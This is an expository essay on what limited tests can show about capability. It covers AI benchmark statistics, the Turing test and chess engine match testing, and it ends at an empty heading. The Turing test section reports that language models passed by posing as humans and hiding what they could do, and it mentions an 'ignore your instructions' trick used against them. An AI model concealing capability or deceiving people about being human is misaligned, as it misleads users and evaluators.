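# How Much a Limited Test Can Show About What a System Can Do

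## What a test result says about capability

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do. An evaluator (a person, a program or another AI model) gives the system tasks, grades the output and reports a score, usually the share of tasks solved. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and grading rules that many evaluators use so that they can compare systems. Most systems they test today are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and use software tools.

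People who read a score usually care about tasks outside the test. If a model fixed 75% of the bugs in a benchmark, a company wants to know how well it would do on the company's own bugs. The company has to infer this from a sample of the model's behaviour, because nobody has seen the model work on those bugs yet. Psychologists and exam boards have worked on this kind of inference for about a century, and AI evaluators have borrowed many of their tools.

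### Scores and capabilities

A score is a record of what a system did on particular tasks. A capability is what the system can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, such as a time limit or a set of tools. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it "tried". (The quotation marks are theirs, since they don't assume that models have intentions.)

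On this definition, a system can succeed without having the capability. In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever the next question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but it is no evidence that the model can add. A more realistic example is a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers from its training data. A system can also fail despite having the capability. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may get it wrong in bad light, and a model that fails a task with one prompt often solves it with another.

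An evaluator needs a theory of how capability produces scores. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every benchmark result already relies on one, though it is usually unstated. In their view, a score can only be evidence of capability given a theory of what being capable means. Most benchmarks rely on classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century. It treats the observed score as a true score plus random error that averages to zero, so capability is the average success rate and every question counts the same. Item response theory instead assumes a hidden ability and takes each question's difficulty into account when estimating it from the answers. Other theories break capability into separate skills and estimate which ones the test taker has mastered.

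The theory used to analyse a model's answers can change the conclusion about its capability. Jo and Wilson ran seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the answers under four theories. Averages and item response theory produced mostly similar rankings, but one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a higher estimated ability on the task with harder questions. Results from the two skill-based theories differed more sharply on social reasoning. Under one, only weak social reasoning could explain poor movie recommendations. The other also included lack of world knowledge as a possible explanation, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher for the same answers.

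Jo and Wilson accept that engineers can use a benchmark that is merely quick, standard and roughly in line with what users experience, though they point out that the engineer is still deciding which variation to ignore as noise. This standard seems fair when only a development team uses the score, but it is much harder to defend when someone quotes the score to outsiders as a fact about what the model can do. For those cases Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card", on which evaluators write down what a higher score should mean, what structure the tasks have, which conditions they held fixed and whether the conclusion still holds under a different theory.

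### Measuring evidence in bits

If we know how probable each possible test result is under each hypothesis about a system, we can measure how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system solves 80% of tasks of some kind or only 40%. If the system solves a task, that result is twice as probable if the true rate is 80%, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds in favour of 80% therefore double, and a doubling of the odds is called one bit of evidence.

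A failure is evidence for the weaker hypothesis. Its probability is 20% if the true rate is 80%, and 60% if the true rate is 40%. The ratio is one third, so each failure subtracts about 1.6 bits. When tasks are independent, the ratios multiply and the bits add. Fifteen successes add 15 bits and five failures subtract 7.9, leaving 7.1 bits, or odds of about 135 to 1 for the stronger hypothesis. Alan Turing kept the same kind of running total, in units based on powers of ten, while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War.

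These are changes in the odds, so the final odds also depend on the starting odds. An evaluator who initially thought 80% was one-tenth as likely as 40% would end up favouring 80% by about 13.5 to 1.

The same score of fifteen out of twenty barely helps distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 70%. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, which is practically zero bits of evidence. The amount of evidence in a test result therefore depends on which hypotheses the evaluator wants to tell apart.

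### Error bars on a small test

Evaluators often want the range of true success rates that fit a result, rather than a comparison of two particular rates. A confidence interval gives such a range. When each task is scored as a success or failure, the binomial model assumes that the tasks are independent trials with the same chance of success, like flips of a weighted coin. If the true rate is p, the share of n tasks solved varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n).

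The Wilson interval, which the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927, contains every true rate p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard deviations of p, with the standard deviation calculated from p. For 15 solved out of 20, it runs from about 53% to 89%. At a true rate of 53.1%, the standard deviation is 11.2 percentage points, 1.96 times that is about 21.9, and 53.1 plus 21.9 is 75. At any lower rate, the observed 75% would be more than 1.96 standard deviations away. This is called a 95% interval because, over many repeated tests, about 95% of the intervals the method produces contain the true rate.

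An interval from 53% to 89% is wide. A system at the low end fails almost half the tasks, while one at the high end fails one in nine. With 150 of 200 tasks solved, the interval narrows to roughly 69% to 80%. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so using ten times as many tasks makes the interval about three times narrower.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to compute error bars for AI scores, which were often published without them. Miller used the standard shortcut, which treats the observed share of correct answers as the true rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, objected that this fails on the small, expensive benchmarks that evaluators increasingly use. If a system gets all 20 questions right, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, as though the true rate were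 certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tens of thousands of tests for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. They recommend either Wilson's method or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all rates as equally likely, which gives nearly the same range for a score of 15 out of 20. They don't object to the shortcut on benchmarks of thousands of questions, but there is little reason to use it on small tests, since the better methods take one line of code.

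A score is noisy partly because of luck on each attempt and partly because of which questions happened to be in the test. Giving the system several attempts at each question reduces only the noise from luck. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second attempt cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

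### When tasks are related

Both the bits and the interval are calculated as if the tasks were independent. In many benchmarks they are not, because several questions are about one passage of text or many bugs come from one piece of software. A system that misreads the passage may get all of those questions wrong, and the evaluator then counts one failure several times.

Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. At ρ = 0, results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and at ρ = 1, the tasks in a group all pass or all fail together. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective number of independent tasks. Suppose the 20 tasks in the earlier example came in four groups of five, with ρ at 0.5. The design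 effect is then 3, the effective number is just under seven, and the interval widens from 53% to 89% to roughly 38% to 94%.

Allowing for grouping can greatly increase a benchmark's standard errors. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that they were 3.05 times as large as standard errors that treat every question as independent. Dividing the number of questions by the square of that ratio shows that they carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which puts the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

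Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision a test of fixed size loses when its problems come from fewer sources. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template yields many versions, the standard deviation of scores between draws was 2.7 points when each of 100 problems came from its own template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. The naive error bars were the same width in both cases, so in the second they contained the true score only about half the time. The loss was smaller for software tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from 12 code repositories, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

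A test that draws on very few sources can't show how much the sources differ. Qiu tried to estimate the spread from the test itself by resampling whole repositories. When all 40 tasks came from a single repository, there was nothing to resample, and none of the resulting intervals contained the target score. Taking ρ from earlier results restored coverage for single-attempt scores to between 93% and 98%. Similarly, when Bowyer and colleagues simulated small grouped tests, only a Bayesian method that modeled the grouping had the right coverage at every size.

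### The success curve

So far every task has had the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Item response theory replaces the single rate with a curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here p is the chance of solving a task and e is about 2.718. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and p depends only on the difference between them. When they are equal, p is 50%. It rises to 88% when ability is two units above difficulty and falls to 12% when ability is two units below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e. Jo and Wilson describe a version that adds a weight for how strongly each question depends on ability. The simple formula sets this weight to 1.

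On this curve, equal scores can mean different abilities if the tasks differ in difficulty. A system that solves 75% of a set of equally hard tasks has an ability 1.1 units above their difficulty. If the formula holds, the same system would solve about 96% of tasks two units easier and about 29% of tasks two units harder. Without the difficulty of the tasks, a score of 75% is not enough to determine the system's ability or predict how it would do on other tasks.

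The tasks worth setting are those that a system might plausibly fail, because they provide most of the evidence about its ability. On a task four units below its ability, a system has a 98% chance of success, and a system one unit stronger has a 99% chance. A pass on that task therefore provides less than 0.02 bits of evidence for distinguishing the two systems.

### From tested tasks to untested ones

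The twenty results alone do not show that the interval of 53% to 89% applies to tasks in general. Suppose one system can solve only the fifteen tasks it solved in the test, while another can solve the same fifteen and three quarters of all tasks outside the test. Both hypotheses give the observed results the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test provides no evidence for choosing between them.

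The same test results can fit more than one description of what a system can do. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with emeralds. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the puzzle to benchmarks. If a test supplies the relevant text with each legal question, a high score fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". The two descriptions differ on how well the system would do if a lawyer asked for research that needs current sources. Adding more questions of the same kind may never show which description is right.

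Something outside the results has to connect the tested tasks to the rest, and evaluators mostly rely on one of three assumptions.

Random sampling is the simplest basis for drawing conclusions about tasks outside the test. If someone draws the test tasks at random from a large population after the system is finished, and the system can solve only a handful of tasks in that population, the test is very unlikely to include fifteen that it can solve. Miller's error bars depend on treating the questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar questions. The error bars on generalized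 accuracy are wider because they must also account for chance in which questions the test contains. In the results that accompany *New Report*, NIST's announcement of this work, some pairs of models differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Benchmark builders rarely sample questions at random. They write or collect the ones they can get. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) lists three conditions for reading a score as performance on a kind of task: representative items, enough of them, and a test set independent of the test taker. The last condition fails if the training data contains the questions. For a broad ability like "reasoning", Freiesleben adds that scores should rise and fall with scores for related abilities, such as working memory, and should not track abilities that theory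 treats as unrelated.

A second assumption is that one underlying ability drives success on both the tested and the untested tasks. This is a stronger assumption than random sampling, but it allows a result on one benchmark to be evidence about performance on another. Researchers can also check it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores on many benchmarks to estimate the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. It compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading AI companies report publicly with estimates from benchmarks they don't report, and found no statistically significant sign that the companies had tuned their models to the reported ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found that a statistical model with hidden capabilities predicted results on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark better than formulas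 based on scale did. Both findings give the assumption some support for the benchmarks involved, but not for kinds of task that no benchmark covers.

Evaluators may instead assume a known order of difficulty, so that a system that solves hard tasks can be expected to solve easier ones. The order is difficult to know, however, because one that seems obvious to people may not hold for a machine. When NIST's researchers used the answers of 22 leading models to estimate the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

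### Three sources of error

Even when the tested tasks are a sound basis for conclusions about untested ones, a score can mislead if the evaluator made too few observations. Intervals and design effects account for this error, including when a test has no successes, and testing more independent tasks reduces it.

Adding tasks to a test doesn't make up for too little elicitation, which is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a system to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, more attempts or further training. If a system scores 40% with a poor prompt but would score 80% with a good one, a thousand tasks with the poor prompt will produce a narrow confidence interval around 40%.

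Unreliable grading is a separate problem, and a hard one when the system is more capable than its grader. If a system solves 75% of its tasks and the grader passes every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, the expected score is 77.5%, however long the test is. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reviews five widely used set-ups for testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and finds that none has had its grading step assessed. Someone still has to show that a fixed grading rule picks out the work the evaluator cares about, and if a language model does part of the grading, someone has to compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on that same benchmark.

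## The Turing test: what a short conversation can establish

In the Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. The test produces only a short transcript and a verdict. Philosophers have long argued about how much these can establish, and part of the argument depends on how many conversations a machine could store.

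### From a transcript to a capability

Turing began with a party game. An interrogator in another room puts written questions to a man and a woman and must work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, as Proudfoot explains in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

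People often quote a different standard, that the machine must fool 30% of interrogators in five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. He expected that the average interrogator would then have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, splits the inference from passing the test to being intelligent into two steps: a machine that passes has given sensible replies, and anything that gives sensible replies is intelligent. But the transcript covers only the questions the interrogator asked, and a monkey at a typewriter could, with extraordinary luck, type a sensible reply to each of them. To credit the machine with a capability, we need to know that it would also have replied sensibly to other questions.

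### Block's stored-reply machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could reply sensibly throughout a conversation without being intelligent. Block imagined a team of programmers who write down a sensible reply to everything a questioner could type in the first turn, then a reply to everything the questioner could type next, and so on for an hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

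Block's machine would reply sensibly in any conversation of up to an hour, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The brilliant moves are no evidence that the person copying them is brilliant.

One objection is that the machine would be impossibly large. Block estimated that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, with perhaps 10^15 meaningful choices for each, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. That seems right. But an evaluator wants to know whether a machine that actually exists could be working this way, so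 size matters a great deal.

### Counting the conversations

The tree needs only one stored reply for each sequence of remarks the questioner could make, so its size depends only on the questioner's side of the conversation. Suppose that side carries 500 bits. Bits here measure choice rather than evidence, and each one doubles the number of things the questioner might have typed. English carries only about one bit per character, because readers can largely predict each letter from the ones before it, so 500 bits is about 100 words.

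The table then needs 2^500 entries, or about 10^150. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^70 replies.

A machine might store only part of the table. With one reply per atom, the table would cover about one in 10^70 of the possible conversations. If the questioner picks a conversation at random, a machine that can always reply sensibly is therefore about 10^70 times more likely to pass than one with the partial table. Passing one short conversation thus provides more than 230 bits of evidence, compared with the 7 bits from twenty tasks in the earlier example.

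Shieber worked out how long the conversation has to be, assuming almost nothing about how the machine stores its replies. Physics suggests nothing can store information in regions smaller than about 10^−35 metres across. If every region of that size held one bit, a cubic metre would hold 10^105 bits. The part of the universe that could affect us is smaller than 10^79 cubic metres, so it would hold fewer than 10^184 bits. Shieber rounded this up to 10^200.

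A table of that size can cover every possible conversation only until the questioner's side reaches about 670 bits, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. After that, each bit halves the share of conversations the table can cover. The result hardly depends on the physical limit we assume. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the questioner would exceed the table's capacity after 800 words. With a tighter limit of 10^120 bits, it would take about 80.

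Shieber also needed a way to infer how a machine would handle untested conversations from how it handled the tested ones. He borrowed one from interactive proofs, in which a checker's random questions leave only a small, known chance of error. Suppose a questioner draws k conversations at random and the machine handles at least 75% of them. A machine that can handle less than half of all conversations would do this well with a probability below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

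This calculation relies on the previous section's assumption of random sampling, here from all possible conversations, but real questioners don't choose their remarks at random.

### The same argument with sums

This argument is hard to apply to conversation because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque therefore used addition instead. He was responding to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions.

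In Levesque's version, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the sum. One book that would let them do this gives the sum for every possible list. It would need 10^200 entries, although each list fits on a single page. Even a book with 10^20 of those entries would almost never contain the right one.

Another book, only a few pages long, is enough for the same task. It has a table of sums for pairs of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left, carrying as needed. Levesque argues that someone who memorised this book would really be adding, even if they didn't know the procedure was called addition.

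Whether correct answers show that the person can add depends on the size of the problem. A table of the sums of two ten-digit numbers would need 10^20 entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, so the person could be looking those answers up. A person who uses some stored answers may still be adding. Someone with a device that stores all those pairwise sums could use it to add longer lists, and Levesque counts this as ordinary addition with very large digits.

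Levesque concludes that if nobody can fake adding twenty numbers by looking up the answers, it is ludicrous to think that anyone could fake unrestricted conversation that way. The argument is convincing for arithmetic, because there is no shortcut to summing a list of random digits, but whether it holds for conversation depends on how unrestricted the questions are.

### Tricks and easy questions

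A program doesn't need a giant table if it ignores most of what the user types. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitates a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. In Block's example, if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA picks out "father" and asks what else comes to mind about their father. If it finds no keyword, it returns to an earlier remark or prints a stock line. The counting argument doesn't apply to ELIZA, since one rule covers an enormous number of inputs, but its replies make sense only as long as the user talks the way a patient might.

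Block suggested combining tricks like these with a fairly small tree of stored replies. Such a machine wouldn't have to be perfect, because people also misread questions, get bored and ramble. Levesque describes an even simpler program that answers everything with "I love the Yankees!" and so passes for a fanatical baseball fan.

Easy questions also make the table smaller. If a questioner makes eight remarks, each chosen from the same 30 stock remarks, there are about 650 billion possible conversations (39 bits), and the replies would fit on a handful of hard disks. The table's size depends on how many other things the questioner could plausibly have typed, and the length of the transcript is a poor guide to that.

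Shieber describes a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the program handles well. Someone who only reads the transcript may find it very convincing and be unable to distinguish it from a wider test, but the questioner has learned nothing about how the program would handle other subjects.

### The five-minute experiments

For decades, no program passed the test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four asking questions and four answering them. The questioner chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was human. There were 1,023 rounds in total, and the typical conversation had eight messages.

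The main systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt gave some background and told the model to convince the questioner that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, served as baselines. The table gives the share of games in which the questioner judged the program to be the human.

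| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if its share is not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Both models pass with the persona prompt. ELIZA's low score indicates that the questioners could spot at least one program. If they had guessed every time, ELIZA would also have scored about 50%.

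This criterion is easier to meet with a smaller test. Undergraduates chose LLaMa as the human in 49 of 108 games, and the Wilson interval for that result runs from 36% to 55%, so they may have been identifying it correctly in almost two-thirds of games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish on only 36 games, with 17 correct final verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. Excluding the undecided ones, the interval for the judges' accuracy runs from 35% to 67%.

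The result for GPT-4.5 is much stronger. Its 73% comes from 254 games and is well above chance in both groups, so questioners picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

Five minutes may be too short. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Their participants needed more than five minutes, and the researchers suggest that short time limits explain the earlier passes.

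Jones and Bergen tested this by repeating their experiment with 205 new online participants and a fixed 15 minutes. Questioners chose GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. So time pressure can't be the whole explanation, and differences in models and prompts probably matter too. The systems have also passed only in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken English, judges took the best system for a human 38% of the time and real speakers 87% of the time.

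The counting argument shows that stored conversations can't explain LLaMa-3.1-405B's results unless the questioners kept to a narrow range of remarks. The model consists of 405 billion numbers, or about 6.5 trillion bits if each takes 16 bits. Once the questioner's side of a conversation carries more than 43 bits, which is about nine words, the model has too few bits to store even one for each possible conversation.

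### What the questioners were looking for

Jones and Bergen found that questioners made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind. Questioners were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling them to ignore their instructions, but few did so. It isn't clear whether these methods improved accuracy or whether better questioners happened to use them.

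The scores would make little sense as measurements of intelligence. ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o. Some questioners picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one remarked that an AI wouldn't be "so rude". GPT-4.5's share rose from 36% to 73% when the researchers told it what sort of person to play. The model was the same, so the difference came from how well its style matched what questioners expected of a human.

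Those expectations also explain how a program can seem more human than a person. One of the most reliable reasons for a verdict was that the witness didn't know something an AI would know. A model that showed everything it could do would be identified as an AI, so success depends partly on hiding capability. Bergen told UC San Diego, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

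A program's score therefore depends partly on who questions it. The undergraduates did better than the online participants against every program, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often did not consistently help. Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts, pay people for correct verdicts or let them practise with feedback. Doing any of these might lower the programs' pass rates.

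Researchers have since reused the conversations as test material. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives 557 pairs of them to automated judges, which have to pick out the human. The judges can't ask their own questions, so they have to rely on the ones the original questioners asked.

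## Chess engine matches: how many games show which player is stronger

The rules of chess settle who won, so the result doesn't depend on a judge, as it partly does in a Turing test. This lets developers compare chess programs, known as engines, by having them play each other, even when the engines are far stronger than any human. Developers can detect a change that lifts an engine's score from 500 points per 1,000 games to 501 or 502. The number of games they need depends on how many bits of evidence each game provides.

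### Elo ratings as a success curve

Most chess organisations rate players with a system devised by Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970, as Berg notes in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win scores one point and a draw half a point. If we ignore draws, the expected score is the chance of winning. That chance is 50% for equal players and 91%, or odds of ten to one, for a player rated 400 Elo points higher.

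This is the first section's success curve in different units. The opponent's rating replaces the task's difficulty, and one unit of ability on the earlier scale equals about 174 Elo points.

Real results can differ from the curve. According to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), the results of 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 departed from the official table of expected scores. FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024 to make results match the table again.

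### From bits to games

Suppose we want to know whether player A is 100 points stronger than player B or exactly as strong. Under the first hypothesis A wins 64% of games, and under the second 50%. A win for A is 1.28 times as probable under the first, so it adds 0.356 bits in favour of a 100-point lead. A loss is 0.72 times as probable and subtracts 0.474 bits. If A really is 100 points stronger, the average game adds

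0.64 × 0.356 − 0.36 × 0.474 = 0.057 bits

Statisticians call this average the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses. If the true chance of winning is p and the rival hypothesis puts it at q, the divergence is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The bits from separate games add up, so the number of games needed is roughly the bits wanted divided by the average bits per game. Twenty-to-one evidence is 4.3 bits, which takes about 75 games at 0.057 bits per game. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps, always against the hypothesis that the players are equal.

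| True rating gap | Chance of winning | Bits per game | Games for twenty-to-one evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.56 | 8 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.20 | 21 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.057 | 75 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 0.015 | 290 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.0006 | 7,200 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 0.000024 | 180,000 |

When a small gap in strength between two players is halved, it takes about four times as many games to show which is stronger. This is because each win is weaker evidence and the stronger player's wins outnumber the losses by less.

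These figures are averages, and luck can easily make a single match turn out differently. If A is 100 points stronger and the match lasts exactly 75 games, the evidence will still point towards equality about one time in ten.

People often stop engine matches far too soon to tell which player is stronger. Uski, in *Stockfish 5 months progress?*, reported a 400-game match in which a release of the engine Stockfish beat a version five months newer by 200.5 to 199.5, and concluded that there had been no progress. But if we treat the games as independent, the 95% interval on that result is about 24 Elo points either way. Another forum member replied that 400 games couldn't detect a small improvement. Uski had better evidence from matches of 20,000 and 60,000 games, which supported the same conclusion.

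### The cost of a weak opponent

The number of games also depends on the opponent. It takes about 21 games to tell a 200-point lead from equality if the lead is real, and about 19 if the players are equal. If we already know A is much stronger than B and want to know whether the lead is 800 points or 1,000, the hypotheses are still 200 points apart, but we need about 650 games if the lead is 800 and about 950 if it is 1,000.

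This is because A wins nearly every game with either lead. A loses about one game in 101 with an 800-point lead, and about one in 317 with a 1,000-point lead. Each win gives only 0.01 bits of evidence for the larger lead, so telling the two leads apart depends almost entirely on counting rare losses.

Rare losses can also have causes unrelated to chess. If A is really 1,000 points ahead but its program crashes once in 150 games, it will lose about 1% of games and appear only 800 points ahead, and playing more games won't correct the error.

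A stronger opponent solves both problems. If player C is already known to be 800 points above B, A can play C instead. It then takes about 20 games to tell whether A is equal to C or 200 points ahead. Adaptive exams use the same principle to select questions, and a benchmark without hard tasks has the same weakness as a match against B.

### Stopping when there is enough evidence

An evaluator rarely knows the gap in advance, so it is hard to choose the right length for a match. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proposed letting the results decide. Wald's method, the sequential probability ratio test, works like this for the 100-point example:

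1. Choose the two hypotheses, here that the players are equal and that A is 100 points stronger.
2. Choose the acceptable error rates. Suppose we accept a 5% chance of declaring A stronger when the players are equal, and a 5% chance of the opposite mistake.
3. Work out the stopping bounds. The upper one is a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the lower one is 1/19. In bits these are +4.25 and −4.25.
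4. Start at zero and update the total after each game, adding 0.356 for a win and subtracting 0.474 for a loss.
5. Stop when the total reaches a bound, and accept the hypothesis on that side.

Twelve straight wins would end the match in A's favour, and nine straight losses would end it the other way.

Checking an ordinary significance test after every game and stopping once the result is convincing makes a false positive more likely, because each extra look is another chance for a lucky streak to cross the significance threshold. The sequential probability ratio test allows a check after every game without this problem. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives a short proof. Every sequence of games that ends at the upper bound is at least 19 times as probable if A is stronger as it is if the players are equal. The probabilities of all these sequences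 can't add up to more than 100% if A is stronger, so they can't add up to more than 1/19, or 5.3%, if the players are equal. Allowing for the 5% of matches in which a stronger A fails the test lowers this limit to 5%.

The method saves games because lopsided matches end early. A fixed match with the same error rates would need about 130 games, even if the result was clear after 40. The sequential match takes about 70 on average under either hypothesis. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low can need fewer games on average under either hypothesis. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, the saving is typically about half when both error rates are 3% or less, and approaches three quarters as equal error rates shrink towards zero.

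That guarantee covers only the two strengths named in the hypotheses. If A is really 50 points stronger, midway between them, the total tends neither to rise nor to fall. The average match is then almost as long as the fixed-length one, and some are much longer.

The choice of hypotheses also matters when the result is clear. Linscott, in *sprt and margin of error*, responded to a puzzling result from a match between two copies of the engine Komodo, one looking eight half-moves ahead and the other seven. The deeper one needed 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws before the test accepted it. The two hypotheses were set at −1.5 and +4.5 Elo points, so close together that each extra win changed the likelihood ratio by only about 2.5%, although the result was overwhelming evidence against equality. Linscott explained that these settings suited small improvements, and that someone who expected a gain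 of 60 or 70 points would choose others.

### Draws and paired games

Those settings came from Fishtest, the system that the Stockfish project uses to test proposed changes to its engine. Fishtest uses volunteers' computers to play the changed version against the current one. At this level of play, about half the games end in draws even when the developers try to prevent them, so the arithmetic needs adjusting.

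For a given average score, draws reduce the number of games needed because half-point results make the scores vary less. Without draws, the variance of a single game's score is 0.25. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) reprints a short-game test from May 2026 in which 49% of games were drawn and the variance was 0.128. With that variance, twenty-to-one evidence for a 2-point rating gap takes about 93,000 games instead of 180,000.

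If two engines defend so well that they draw almost every game, the stronger one has few chances to win, so the gap between their scores is smaller and harder to detect. Developers therefore start the games from openings that give one side an advantage. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends this for strong engines, and balanced openings for weaker ones. Openings can also be too one-sided. Stockfish users discussed this concern about the project's own collection in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, though one replied that they saw no urgent need to change it.

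An unbalanced opening would be unfair in a single game, so the engines play each opening twice and swap sides. If White wins both games, each engine gets one point. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how Fishtest scores each pair of games as one observation with five possible results, from two losses to two wins, which greatly reduces the number of games needed.

In the May 2026 results, scoring the games in pairs lowers the variance per game from 0.128 to 0.064, which halves the required match length again, to about 46,000 games. The two games of a pair tend to have opposite results because the same colour has the advantage in both. Their correlation ρ is about −0.5, so the design effect from the first section is 0.5 and each game gives as much information as two independent games.

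Draws and openings affect how much a game shows about which engine is stronger, so Fishtest sets its bounds in "normalized Elo", which divides an engine's lead by the noise in the results. The number of games needed then depends only on the bounds, and it rises with the inverse square of the gap between them. A normalized point equals an ordinary one when there are no draws or paired games. In the May 2026 test, one ordinary point equaled about two normalized points.

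### How Fishtest decides

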